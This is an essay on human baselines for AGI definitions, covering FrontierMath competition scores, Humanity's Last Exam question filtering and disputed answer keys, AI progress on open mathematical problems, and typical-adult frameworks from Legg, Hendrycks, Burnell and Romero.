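The research group Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, held a competition at MIT in 2025 to measure how well people do on it. About forty people, including exceptional undergraduates and specialists who had or were working towards advanced degrees, formed eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI. Epoch compared their results with those of o4-mini, then the best AI system on the benchmark,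 at its medium reasoning setting.

| | Problems solved, out of 23 | Score | Score after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% | 30% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 8 | 35% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% | 37% |

The AI beat the average team by about half a problem, but Epoch AI considers the two roughly level because there were so few problems. The AI solved three fewer problems than the teams solved collectively, and it solved none that every team had missed.

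The 19% is an average for teams of four or five people, not for individuals. The 35% is a panel score, which counts a problem as solved if any team solved it. People therefore had eight attempts at each problem while the AI had one, and eight attempts would probably have raised the AI's score too. But the 19% average is a little low as a human baseline, since no team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields tested (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory). Epoch AI estimates that a fair human score for the competition is around 20% to 30%.

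The time limit probably mattered a lot. Participants who answered a survey reported spending an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. At 40 minutes each, a team working on one problem at a time would get through only seven of the 23. Teams could split up, but then fewer people worked on each problem.

The prizes may have lowered the human score as well. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and a bonus point for each field in which they solved a problem. The percentages count every problem equally, so a team trying to win the $1,000 first prize wasn't necessarily trying to maximise its percentage.

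### How three problems moved the human baseline by 17 points

The competition had a different mix of problems from the full benchmark. Four of the 23 were in Tier 1, which is roughly undergraduate level, three were in Tier 2, roughly graduate level, and 16 were in Tier 3, roughly research level. The full benchmark was 20% Tier 1, 40% Tier 2 and 40% Tier 3. To estimate how people would do on the full benchmark, Epoch AI worked out a separate score for each tier and combined them in those proportions:

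estimated score = 0.2 × Tier 1 score + 0.4 × Tier 2 score + 0.4 × Tier 3 score

This raised the average team's score from 19% to 30% and the pooled score from 35% to 52%.

The score depends heavily on three Tier 2 problems, which now carry 40% of the marks. Each is worth about 13 points, compared with 5 for a Tier 1 problem and 2.5 for a Tier 3 problem. The pooled figure of 52% is consistent with solving four Tier 1 problems, two Tier 2 problems and two Tier 3 problems. The "human" score would have been 65% if even one team had solved the remaining Tier 2 problem, and 38% if the teams had solved one fewer.

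The post gives another reason to distrust the reweighting. The same calculation predicts that o4-mini would score about 37% on the full benchmark, but it actually scored 19%, probably because the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than others in the same tiers. This is hard to correct for afterwards. If the reweighting exaggerates human scores by the same factor, the 30% and 52% fall to about 15% and 27%. That correction is crude, since people and models don't find the same problems easy, but it shows how uncertain the human estimates are.

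The author still chose 30% to 50% as the most informative human baseline and expected AI to pass it by the end of 2025. This range depends heavily on the step the author had just questioned.

The late-2026 model Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, a harder set of problems that the MIT competition didn't include, so the competition gives no human score to compare it with. But teams that struggled with Tier 3 would almost certainly score far lower than Astra on Tier 4 in an afternoon. The people who wrote the problems might reach 100% as a group, because each of them presumably knows the answer to their own.

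A correct number also doesn't show how the model found it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that hard mathematics tests don't obviously test reasoning, and quotes earlier research that found models often reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning. A 20-digit answer rules out most guessing, but a model could still extrapolate a pattern from small cases, as human contestants do, and be right without being able to prove anything.

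### Questions that survive because AI fails them

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and graduate degree holders. One question is about how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird supports. Another requires finding the closed syllables in a line of Biblical Hebrew, using recent research on how medieval readers pronounced it.

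Contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, and each had to show that the leading models of the time got their question wrong. Every model in the check had to miss an exact-answer question, but one could get a multiple-choice question right, since it might have guessed. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions for human reviewers.

This filter makes the first AI scores hard to interpret. Suppose a model and a person can each answer half of a pool of 1,000 questions, with no correlation between the questions each gets right. If the test maker throws out the 500 questions that the model answered correctly, the model scores 0% on the remaining test and the person scores about 50%, although they did equally well on the original pool. On HLE, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0%, and the test makers had used both to filter the questions. Phan and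 colleagues acknowledge that low scores were partly by design. Later models weren't used in the filtering, so their scores are more informative, though they probably share some of the older models' weaknesses.

The filter also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the filter keeps the question. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 have wrong keys. If the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950, the filter keeps 190 of those and all 50 with wrong keys. The filter alone has raised the error rate from 5% to 21%.

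Human reviewers then have to find the errors, which is difficult when the subject is obscure. HLE's reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they didn't have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. Phan and colleagues later offered rewards for finding errors and recruited students to solve a sample of the questions in full. They also had outside experts audit samples of 200 questions and gave the original authors a chance to reply. The final estimate was that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions.

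For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18%. It would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. Phan and colleagues argue that several reviewers are necessary because one may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed. They add that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which are hard to verify from the published literature. That is a reasonable explanation for the disagreements, but if an answer rests on one person's laboratory experience, nobody else can easily tell whether the key is wrong.

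The disputes lower the highest score anyone could expect. If every disputed answer key were wrong, a flawless test-taker would get about 85%. Claude Fable 5.1's 65% would then be 20 points below the highest possible score instead of 35. Some of the disputed keys are surely right, so the real ceiling is probably somewhat higher than 85%.

Very little human data exists to compare with the models' scores. Phan and colleagues describe the gap between AI and "the expert human frontier", but their results list only models. *ReThinker* (2026), a paper on scientific reasoning by AI, puts human experts' average accuracy above 90% without citing a source. That figure is hard to believe for independent experts, because expert reviewers disputed about 15% of the answers. It might be closer to the truth for contributors answering their own questions.

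Nobody could do well on the whole exam, since that would require expertise in hummingbird anatomy, higher category theory and Tiberian Hebrew, among other subjects. To get a useful baseline, researchers would give each question to several specialists who hadn't written it, allow them a few hours and a library, and report their scores by subject. That would be expensive, but "expert level" would finally refer to a measured score.

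AI scores have risen quickly. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives 38.3% as the best score on the leaderboard in January 2026. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% with the help of tools. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues thought models might pass 50% by the end of that year, so progress on this test was a little slower than they considered plausible. Progress on research mathematics was much faster than almost anyone expected.

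### Problems that every human has failed

Unlike the questions on an exam with an answer key, which somebody has supposedly answered, open problems in mathematics have no known solution, so the human score is zero whichever mathematicians are on the panel. A model also can't have memorised the solution, unless it was in an old paper and nobody had noticed.

AI systems started to solve such problems in large numbers in 2026. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

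Only a minority of the AI results were counterexamples. The success would be less impressive if the systems had mainly searched through huge numbers of cases until one broke a conjecture. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted a similar share of counterexamples, 21%, in OpenAI's October 2026 release of results on 372 open problems.

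A list of famous solved problems is flawed as a test because it leaves out the failures. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a rate of 9%. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as full solutions, so the rate of full solutions was about 6%. These rates are extraordinary, given that humans had solved none of the same problems. But someone who reads only about the successes might think the model can solve most of what it tries.

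This is why Epoch AI built a fixed set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the set as a "denominator" for AI's contributions, and says that mathematicians helped to sort the problems by significance. The set has had 50 problems since July 2026. The problems are chosen so that a program can check a solution even though nobody knows one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* gives the example of finding a polynomial with a prescribed set of symmetries. Nobody has found the polynomial, but checking a proposed one is comparatively easy.

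The nearest thing to an answer key for proofs is a proof checker such as Lean, a program that verifies every logical step. Of OpenAI's 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. One of the most striking results restricts where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. Its statement is easy to check because it is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

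A perfect score on open problems may be impossible. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* charts 1,221 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which 576 had been resolved by 17 October 2026. Three of the remaining problems are independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, so they can't be proved or disproved from those axioms. The 576 include problems that people solved without AI, so the 47% resolved isn't an AI score.

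### Who solved them?

It can be hard to decide who took the test. Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) quotes further figures from djbinder's analysis. Of the 95 top-300 problems resolved in 2026, people working without AI resolved seven, while AI systems or people working with them resolved 88. The 88 therefore include both solutions that a model found by itself and solutions for which a mathematician may have chosen the approach.

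Epoch AI counts a problem as "solved by AI" only if the AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. In one case, one human author said it was practically impossible to separate the human and AI reasoning, and another said that people had made some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI left that problem off its list. This rule probably undercounts what AI can do, but the alternative would give a model credit for people's ideas.

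Adding up results from different AI systems creates a further problem. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that an internal OpenAI model, more capable than Astra, produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what OpenAI can build than of what Astra can do. A count such as "32 of the top 100" also combines several companies' models and many separate attempts, which makes it a panel score for machines. It would be inconsistent to object to panel scores for people but accept this one as a description of a single system.

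Mathematicians also disagree about how original the work is. In July 2026, Epoch AI wrote that even AI's most impressive contributions had so far applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant further step. Some reactions to the October results were more generous. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer writes that OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions applied a construction from ergodic theory, which he had used in unexpected places himself, to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Tim Santens had thought of the zeta function result as "complete science fiction".

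Sauer's example is compatible with Epoch AI's view, because the technique was already known. But it is good evidence of generality within mathematics. A system that had learned to solve only one kind of problem would be unlikely to recognise that the same technique works on two very different problems.

### Do hard exams measure anything beyond themselves?

Riemer and Peter, writing in January 2026, argue that benchmarks measure task performance, not intelligence. When a person does well on the bar exam, we can predict that they will be a competent lawyer, because the understanding they needed to pass is also useful in the job. Riemer and Peter argue that the same result from a language model shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions. They add that developers optimise their models for leaderboards, which improves only the test scores.

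In mathematics, higher exam scores have come with success on problems outside the exam, which we wouldn't expect if models were only getting better at the particular exam. The best models went from 2% on FrontierMath at its launch to 97.6% on its hardest tier less than two years later, and over the same period AI went from solving school problems to solving open ones. A developer can't train a model on the answer to a problem that nobody has solved. Machine-checked proofs also address the worry that a model reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, since a wrong step would make the check fail.

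Riemer and Peter could reply that proving theorems is just another task. But by that reasoning, no achievement could ever count as evidence of intelligence, even in people, whose intelligence we also infer from what they do. Riemer and Peter separately argue that humans have bodies, needs and goals, while language models have only language. That may be true, but it is a claim about what intelligence is, and no exam score could confirm or refute it.

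Their point about the bar exam is much stronger as a warning about predicting performance in one field from performance in another. A person who can do research mathematics can nearly always fill in a spreadsheet, so an employer can use a hard exam result to judge how someone will do easier work that the exam never tested. This inference is unreliable for AI models. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of office work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 8 points higher than Astra on HLE but 10 points lower on AutomationBench.

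Even the order of difficulty is different. Phan and colleagues cautioned that a high score on HLE would not by itself suggest that a model could do research autonomously. But AI systems were making significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026, before HLE was anywhere near saturated. The best score in OpenAI's September comparison was still 65%. Part of the reason is that some of HLE's answers are disputed, and another part is that it tests facts, such as details about hummingbird tendons, that aren't needed to prove a theorem.

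Mathematics also suits a system that can try many times and discard its failures. Each of OpenAI's 372 results took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. A proof checker can pick out many of the good attempts, and the failed ones do no harm. Most jobs have no such checker, and mistakes can do harm. A 9% success rate is a historic achievement on open problems in mathematics, but it would be unacceptable in accounting.

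## Should the bar be a typical adult?

If the bar is a typical adult, a machine is an AGI once it can do the mental work that people typically can, whether or not it can also do research. An AI could prove theorems that no mathematician could prove and still fall short of this bar because it fails at things almost any adult can do.

Most people would probably fall short of the leading versions of the typical-adult bar, even though it sounds low. Those versions require a machine to be at least typical at everything, and hardly anyone meets that standard.

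### The argument from examples

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a definition of AGI must be wrong if nearly all people fail it, because people are our standard examples of general intelligence. Many definitions require an AGI to do anything that any human can do. That amounts to genius in every field at once, since "any human" includes Einstein, though it sounds like normal human ability. The essay objects that people present AGI as a human-level milestone and then call it distant because AI hasn't reached a level that almost no human reaches.

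In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg, who helped coin the term AGI, makes a similar argument for setting the bar at what people can typically do. If the bar were lower, an AI could pass while failing at things we expect of anyone. If it were much higher, many people would fail, although we believe people have general intelligence.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an article by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They treat humans as clear cases of general intelligence and a pocket calculator as a clear case of its absence, despite its superhuman arithmetic, but they think any exact threshold between such cases is arbitrary. A bar at the average person's level would exclude about half of humanity, so if everyone with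 ordinary abilities counts, the bar has to be well below average, though this argument doesn't determine exactly where.

Legg adopted this anchor after trying to define intelligence without one. In his thesis work, he tried to define it mathematically as the ability to succeed in a huge range of environments, with simpler environments counting for more. But how simple an environment is depends on which computer you use to describe it, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one computer. A different choice changes the weights, and so can change which of two systems counts as more intelligent. In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Legg said that human intelligence in a human-like environment is the natural reference point, because we know that it exists and what it can do, and matching it would matter economically and philosophically.

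The essay also makes a practical argument: if AGI means a machine that equals the best human at everything, people may ignore a lot of alarming progress before any machine qualifies. It therefore proposes several smaller milestones. "Baby AGI" can solve new problems at a level well within the human range, even if below average, and the essay says it already exists. "Weak AGI" reasons as well as an average person but may lack abilities such as long-term memory. "Strong AGI" can do everything that an average person can do on a computer. The essay classes a machine that equals the best humans as a form of superintelligence.

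### Did AGI ever mean an ordinary person?

One commenter on the essay argued the opposite, that a definition is bad if it includes most humans. Most humans can't do the interesting things that humanity does. A machine of ordinary ability would also pose few of the dangers that Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*. People who have read for years that AGI might kill everyone will assume that the term refers to a machine that could.

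The essay's author answered that Bostrom was writing about superintelligence, as his title indicates, and that in the scenario *AI 2027*, too, superintelligence, not AGI, causes human extinction.

Early definitions of AGI support different answers. Gubrud's 1997 paper, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, described systems that could stand in for human intelligence in almost every kind of operation. That would include the work of design offices and laboratories, which suggests an expert. The definition in Goertzel's 2007 book required a system to solve varied problems and learn to solve new ones, which most people can do.

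Legg says he proposed "AGI" as the name of a field of study. Others then began to ask when AGI would arrive, so the term came to mean a kind of machine and needed a definition, which he thinks perhaps he should have supplied. He also recalls that, even in the early days, some people pictured a technology that would transform society. The commenter is right about how some people used the term, but wrong if they mean that everyone used it that way.

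The commenter may also underestimate a machine of ordinary ability. Legg told Patel that human-level AI would be economically transformative, because machines could then do the mental work that people do. In 2025 he said that reaching the typical level wouldn't necessarily revolutionise the world, since the typical person isn't going to invent the successor to quantum theory. These statements are compatible, because a machine could replace a lot of labour without making great discoveries.

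I think the essay is right about what "general" means and the commenter is right about which machines deserve the most worry. But both sides tend to treat ability as a single scale, with the typical adult below the genius. Another commenter pointed out that AI hasn't developed that way. People had assumed that a system with the abilities of GPT models could also do the other things people do on a computer, but it couldn't.

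This uneven profile weakens the essay's practical argument. By the time a machine's worst ability reaches the typical level, its best abilities may be far above any human's. The typical-adult bar would then be a late warning, because the machine could become dangerous in biology or hacking while still failing at something ordinary. Someone who wants an early warning should track the dangerous abilities directly.

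Using a typical adult as the bar also causes problems for skills that most people have never tried to learn. Most people don't know the rules of chess, so a machine that can't play at all would match the median human. One commenter proposed comparing the machine with a median person who has had a month of training, and the essay's author thought some version of this was sensible. Researchers would have to train people before testing them, which would make the bar much harder to measure. But the test would be closer to what many people mean by general intelligence. The researcher Steven Byrnes, for example, emphasises the ability to work out how to do something new.

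### A "well-educated adult" who may not exist

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides these abilities into ten domains using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each domain counts for 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is an AGI.

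| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem involving an integral | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Decide whether two sequences of tones match | 2% | 4% |
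| Storing long-term memories | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | List many uses for a pencil | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape won't fold into a cube | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
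| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new memories. Its 57% dates from 2025, and OpenAI has replaced the model several times since, so the score is weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores for the same two models.

The score tables include no human results. This is a serious omission for a definition based on human ability, because we can't tell whether a well-educated adult would get 100%, 90% or 70%.

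Few people would score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that this score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every domain, not just someone with a degree. A historian who has forgotten her calculus, never learned much science and has no ear for music could lose two points for calculus, two for science and one for musical judgement. She would be a well-educated adult in any ordinary sense, but at 95% she wouldn't meet the definition.

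Other people would lose far more. A deaf person could score at most 88%, because auditory processing is worth ten points and auditory working memory another two. Three points are for generating images and short videos, including a video of somebody typing, which nobody can make without a camera or software. By contrast, Burnell and colleagues say in a footnote that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. That seems right, since deaf people have general intelligence.

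Hendrycks and colleagues say they are measuring abilities that well-educated people often have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. This may be true of each task on its own. But if 80% of graduates can do each of ten unrelated tasks, only about 11% can do all ten. A test made entirely of common abilities can therefore require a rare combination of them, just as a panel's score can be higher than any member's.

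A total below 100% has the opposite weakness, because high scores in some areas can hide a crippling gap in another. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories. They compare this gap to amnesia and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn against mistaking a workaround for an ability. A developer can make up for a model's poor memory by giving it a very long input containing everything it needs, or by letting it search a database. The researchers call these methods "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs take a lot of computing power and won't work for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

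That is a good reason to want AI systems with better memory, but a weaker reason to rate a system below a typical adult, who also keeps a diary and looks things up. If the machine has to work without notes, the people should too, and the comparison would then measure unaided memory rather than the ability to hold down a job.

### Ten faculties and a sample of real people

Burnell and colleagues, whose paper came out of Google DeepMind, start from the human baseline that Hendrycks and colleagues lack. They would rank each system against the adults in their representative sample on ten faculties:

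- Eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and self-control).
- Two faculties that combine the others: problem solving and social cognition.

Only what a system achieves counts, not how it achieves it. This avoids some of the trouble over workarounds, but a good search tool could then pass for a good memory.

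The paper describes how to measure all this but has no results yet. Its charts show imaginary systems. It says good tests are scarcest for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues describe three possible results:

- A system below the human median on one or more faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle in some real situations.
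- A system above the median on all ten matches at least half of the sample and will probably do well in many real situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample across the whole range of abilities. Even then, they would want further checks, since no practical sample captures everything that people can do.

They don't call any of these profiles AGI. But they say that a system that lags behind humans on even one of the ten faculties clearly lacks the generality of human intelligence.

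### How many people are typical at everything?

A person can be above the median on one faculty and below it on another, so far fewer than half of people are above it on all ten. A simple calculation, which doesn't come from Burnell and colleagues, estimates how few by assuming that scores on each faculty follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

If the faculties were unrelated, being above the median on all ten would be like getting heads on ten coin tosses in a row. The chance is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

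In reality, people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, which is fairly strong, the share of people above the median on all ten rises to 1 in 11. We can treat each score as the sum of two equally important parts: general ability, which raises or lowers all ten scores together, and a knack for that particular faculty. A score is above the median if the knack is greater than the person's shortfall in general ability (a negative shortfall means above-average ability). To be above the median on everything, a person needs a shortfall smaller than all ten knacks. These eleven numbers are independent draws from the same bell curve, so each is equally likely to be the smallest, and the shortfall has a 1 in 11 chance.

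| | Unrelated faculties | Every pair correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| People above the median on all ten | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| People above the 99th percentile on all ten | 1 in 10²⁰ | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Bar on each faculty that lets half of people pass all ten | 7th percentile | 14th percentile |

Nobody has collected the data yet, so the real correlations between faculties are unknown. Even at a correlation of 0.7, only about 1 person in 6 would score above the median on every faculty.

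These figures make the labels in the DeepMind framework look odd. If anyone below the median on at least one faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses", then 10 people out of 11 have them. The phrase makes more sense for a machine, which might lack a faculty entirely, but the framework's first category doesn't distinguish such a machine from one at the 49th percentile on its worst faculty.

An above-median system matches at least half of the sample on each faculty, but it's a different half each time. If scores on different faculties had correlations of 0.5, a system exactly at the median on all ten would beat about 1 person in 11 on all ten and lose to another 1 in 11 on all ten. Everyone else would be better than the system at some faculties and worse at others.

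The description of the 99th-percentile system is more accurate. With the same correlations, about 1 person in 15 would outperform it on at least one faculty, so it would match almost anyone. But in a city with a million adults, only about ten would meet this standard themselves by reaching the 99th percentile on every faculty.

Measurement error makes a requirement to pass everything even stricter. If each of ten comparisons is correct 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a system that is above the median on all ten will pass them all only 60% of the time. The more faculties a framework includes, the more likely a good system is to fail at least one by chance.

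A lower bar on each faculty would fit the argument from examples much better. If the bar were around the 14th percentile, about half of people would pass on all ten faculties, and if it were lower still, most would. A machine with a gap as severe as GPT-5's in storing memories would still fail. Every faculty is tested to find things that nearly everyone can do and a machine can't, and a low minimum on each does that without classifying most people as inadequate.

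### Legg's "minimal AGI"

Legg's standard is closer to such a minimum. He defines minimal AGI as a system that can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". In the Google DeepMind interview, he says such an agent would no longer fail in ways that would surprise us in a person. "Full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.

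Legg proposes a test in two stages. First, the AI takes a large set of tasks, perhaps thousands, for which researchers know the typical human performance. It fails if it falls short on any of them. If it passes, a team of people spends a month or two, or longer, looking for something that people can typically do and the AI can't. The team can examine the system's internals. If the team finds nothing, he would call the system an AGI for most practical purposes.

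The second stage is a very good idea. Developers can train a model on any published set of tasks, and the people who choose the tasks will forget some. A hostile team would look for ordinary abilities that nobody thought to test.

But a typical adult would probably fail both stages. Someone with a 99.9% chance of success on each of 1,000 independent tasks has a 37% chance of passing all of them. Repeating the failed tasks would correct for careless slips but not for lasting weaknesses. Many people can't follow a map, remember faces or understand the rules of a new card game. With two months to study one person, a determined team would surely find something that most people can do and this person can't.

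One remedy would be to put several ordinary adults through the same search for weaknesses. If the team found about as many in the AI as in the people, and the AI's were no more serious, it would be fair to call the AI typical. The adults would have to agree to two months of testing, but the result would tell us much more than a rule that disqualifies the AI for a single failure.

Legg gave examples of AI failures in December 2025. AI systems were poor at learning new skills over a long period, which anyone starting a new job has to do. They could recognise cars in a picture but had trouble judging which was bigger when one was further away, or counting the lines that met at a point in a diagram. He saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing any of these failures, though he thought continual learning would need new designs as well as more data.

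At that time, Legg put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. He expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. On 25 November 2026, he put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

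He gave this forecast five days after the Riemann hypothesis result, yet it leaves about a one-in-three chance that AI will still fall short of typical people in some respect at the start of 2028. The forecast is compatible with that result because his standard depends on the system's worst abilities, so even a surprising new result in mathematics is little evidence of whether minimal AGI has arrived.

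### Whose median?

What counts as "typical" also depends on which population the researchers sample. Burnell and colleagues leave out children, as well as adults without an upper secondary education, because they want to know how well systems will cope with real situations. Those situations often require knowledge and abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and usually improve at school.

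This raises the bar by an unknown amount. In the most extreme case, half of all adults would have the required education and all of them would outscore the other half, which would put the educated group's median at the 75th percentile of the whole population. The real groups' scores overlap a great deal, so the effect would be smaller. It would probably be largest for tests of knowledge and smallest for abilities such as attention.

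Excluding people with little schooling from the baseline is reasonable for predicting how useful a system will be in an office. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument from examples. People who left school at twelve can hold a conversation, raise children, run a business and learn a new trade. If a definition of AGI shouldn't exclude most humans, its baseline shouldn't exclude these people.

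Hendrycks and colleagues choose an even narrower group. Their examples are in English, and their general knowledge domain has a separate category for US history. A well-educated adult in Indonesia might do badly on some of these questions and very well on equivalent questions about Indonesia. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adapting the tests to other languages and cultures.

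The broadest baseline is everyone alive. Romero and colleagues point out that the world population includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so it may be easier for an AI to match than a sample of healthy, educated adults. They propose using it anyway, mainly as a fixed unit of measurement. The choice of unit matters less if researchers can place any group of people, or any AI, on the same scale.

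### A scale for everyone alive

On the scale that Romero and colleagues propose, the level of a task depends on how few people in the world can do it:

level = −log_B(p)

Here *p* is the share of the world population that would succeed at the task, and *B* is the base of the logarithm. With a base of 10, a task is at level 1 if 1 person in 10 can do it, level 2 if 1 in 100 can, and level 3 if 1 in 1,000 can.

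One question from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, gives the formula n/P = 140, where *n* is a man's steps per minute and *P* is the length of each step in metres. Bernard's steps are 0.80 metres long, and the student has to calculate his walking speed. He takes 140 × 0.80 = 112 steps a minute, so he walks 89.6 metres a minute, or about 5.4 kilometres an hour. Only 19% of the students succeeded. If the same share of the world population succeeded, the question would be at level 0.72.

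A task that exactly half of humanity can do is at level 0.3, so the typical person is near the bottom of the scale. Most of the scale describes abilities that only a minority have. The scale has the advantage of defining "above human level" by how many people can do something, rather than by how whichever forty people took the test performed.

Romero and colleagues started with an existing system that rates how much a task demands of 18 different abilities, from level 0 to level 5 and above. Its designers assumed a base of about 10 throughout. To check this, Romero and colleagues took items from five sources of human test data and asked language models to estimate how well the world's population would do on them. They grouped the items by the ability each one demands most, averaged the estimated difficulty at each level and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the base.

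The bases turned out to be very different. The last column shows what the formula alone implies for a level 3 task:

| Ability | Fitted base | Share of people who succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention and scanning | 17 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 |
| Forming concepts | 3.2 | 1 in 32 |
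| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 | 1 in 5 |
| Comprehension and expression | 1.6 | 1 in 4 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1 in 2 |

The shares are only illustrative, because the fitted lines also start at different heights. But they show that the original levels could be misleading. An AI at level 3 in both attention and spatial reasoning would look equally good at both, when it might be exceptional at one and ordinary at the other. Some of the fits are also poor. The line for social cognition sloped the wrong way, as if more demanding tasks were easier, which Romero and colleagues attribute to a shortage of difficult examples.

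This depends on how well language models can guess what people can do. Romero and colleagues tested this by giving models the test results of one group, such as women or people from one country, and asking the models to estimate the results of everyone who took the test.

On ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions, the estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, depending on the model. On TIMSS, which tests schoolchildren's mathematics and science in dozens of countries, the average error was 12 to 16 points.

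The paper also reports how far the groups' own results were from the overall results. This is the error one would make without a language model, by assuming that the whole sample resembled the group. It averaged about 7 points on ICAR and 13 on TIMSS. The models roughly halved that error on ICAR. On TIMSS, the best models had about the same error, and the others did worse.

The models' estimates were least accurate for countries unlike those that produce most of their training data. Romero and colleagues divided the TIMSS countries into two clusters. In one, which includes the United States, England and Australia, the correlation between estimated and real success rates was about 0.59. In the other, which includes Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, it was 0.02, so the estimates were almost useless for identifying hard questions. Romero and colleagues find it encouraging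 that the errors follow a pattern. But a scale for the whole world can't rely on a method that works mainly for English-speaking countries.

These tests also don't check the most important estimate, the one for all of humanity, because nobody has a sample of the whole world to compare it with. The models only had to generalise from part of a sample to the rest of it. The original ICAR sample, for instance, had an average age of 26, and about three-quarters of the people in it lived in the United States. Generalising from that sample to all of humanity is a much bigger step than generalising from the women in it to everyone in it.

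The models' estimates of how the world population would score also differ from each other. On TIMSS, DeepSeek's estimates differed from the real test-takers' results by an average of 9 points, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45. If the estimates covered the same questions, DeepSeek's must differ from each of the other models' by at least 34 points on average. That gap is easily large enough to change whether an AI looks better or worse than a typical person.

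Giving even twenty of these questions to random samples of adults in a few dozen countries would show which model, if any, is close to the truth.

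## Should the bar be an expert?

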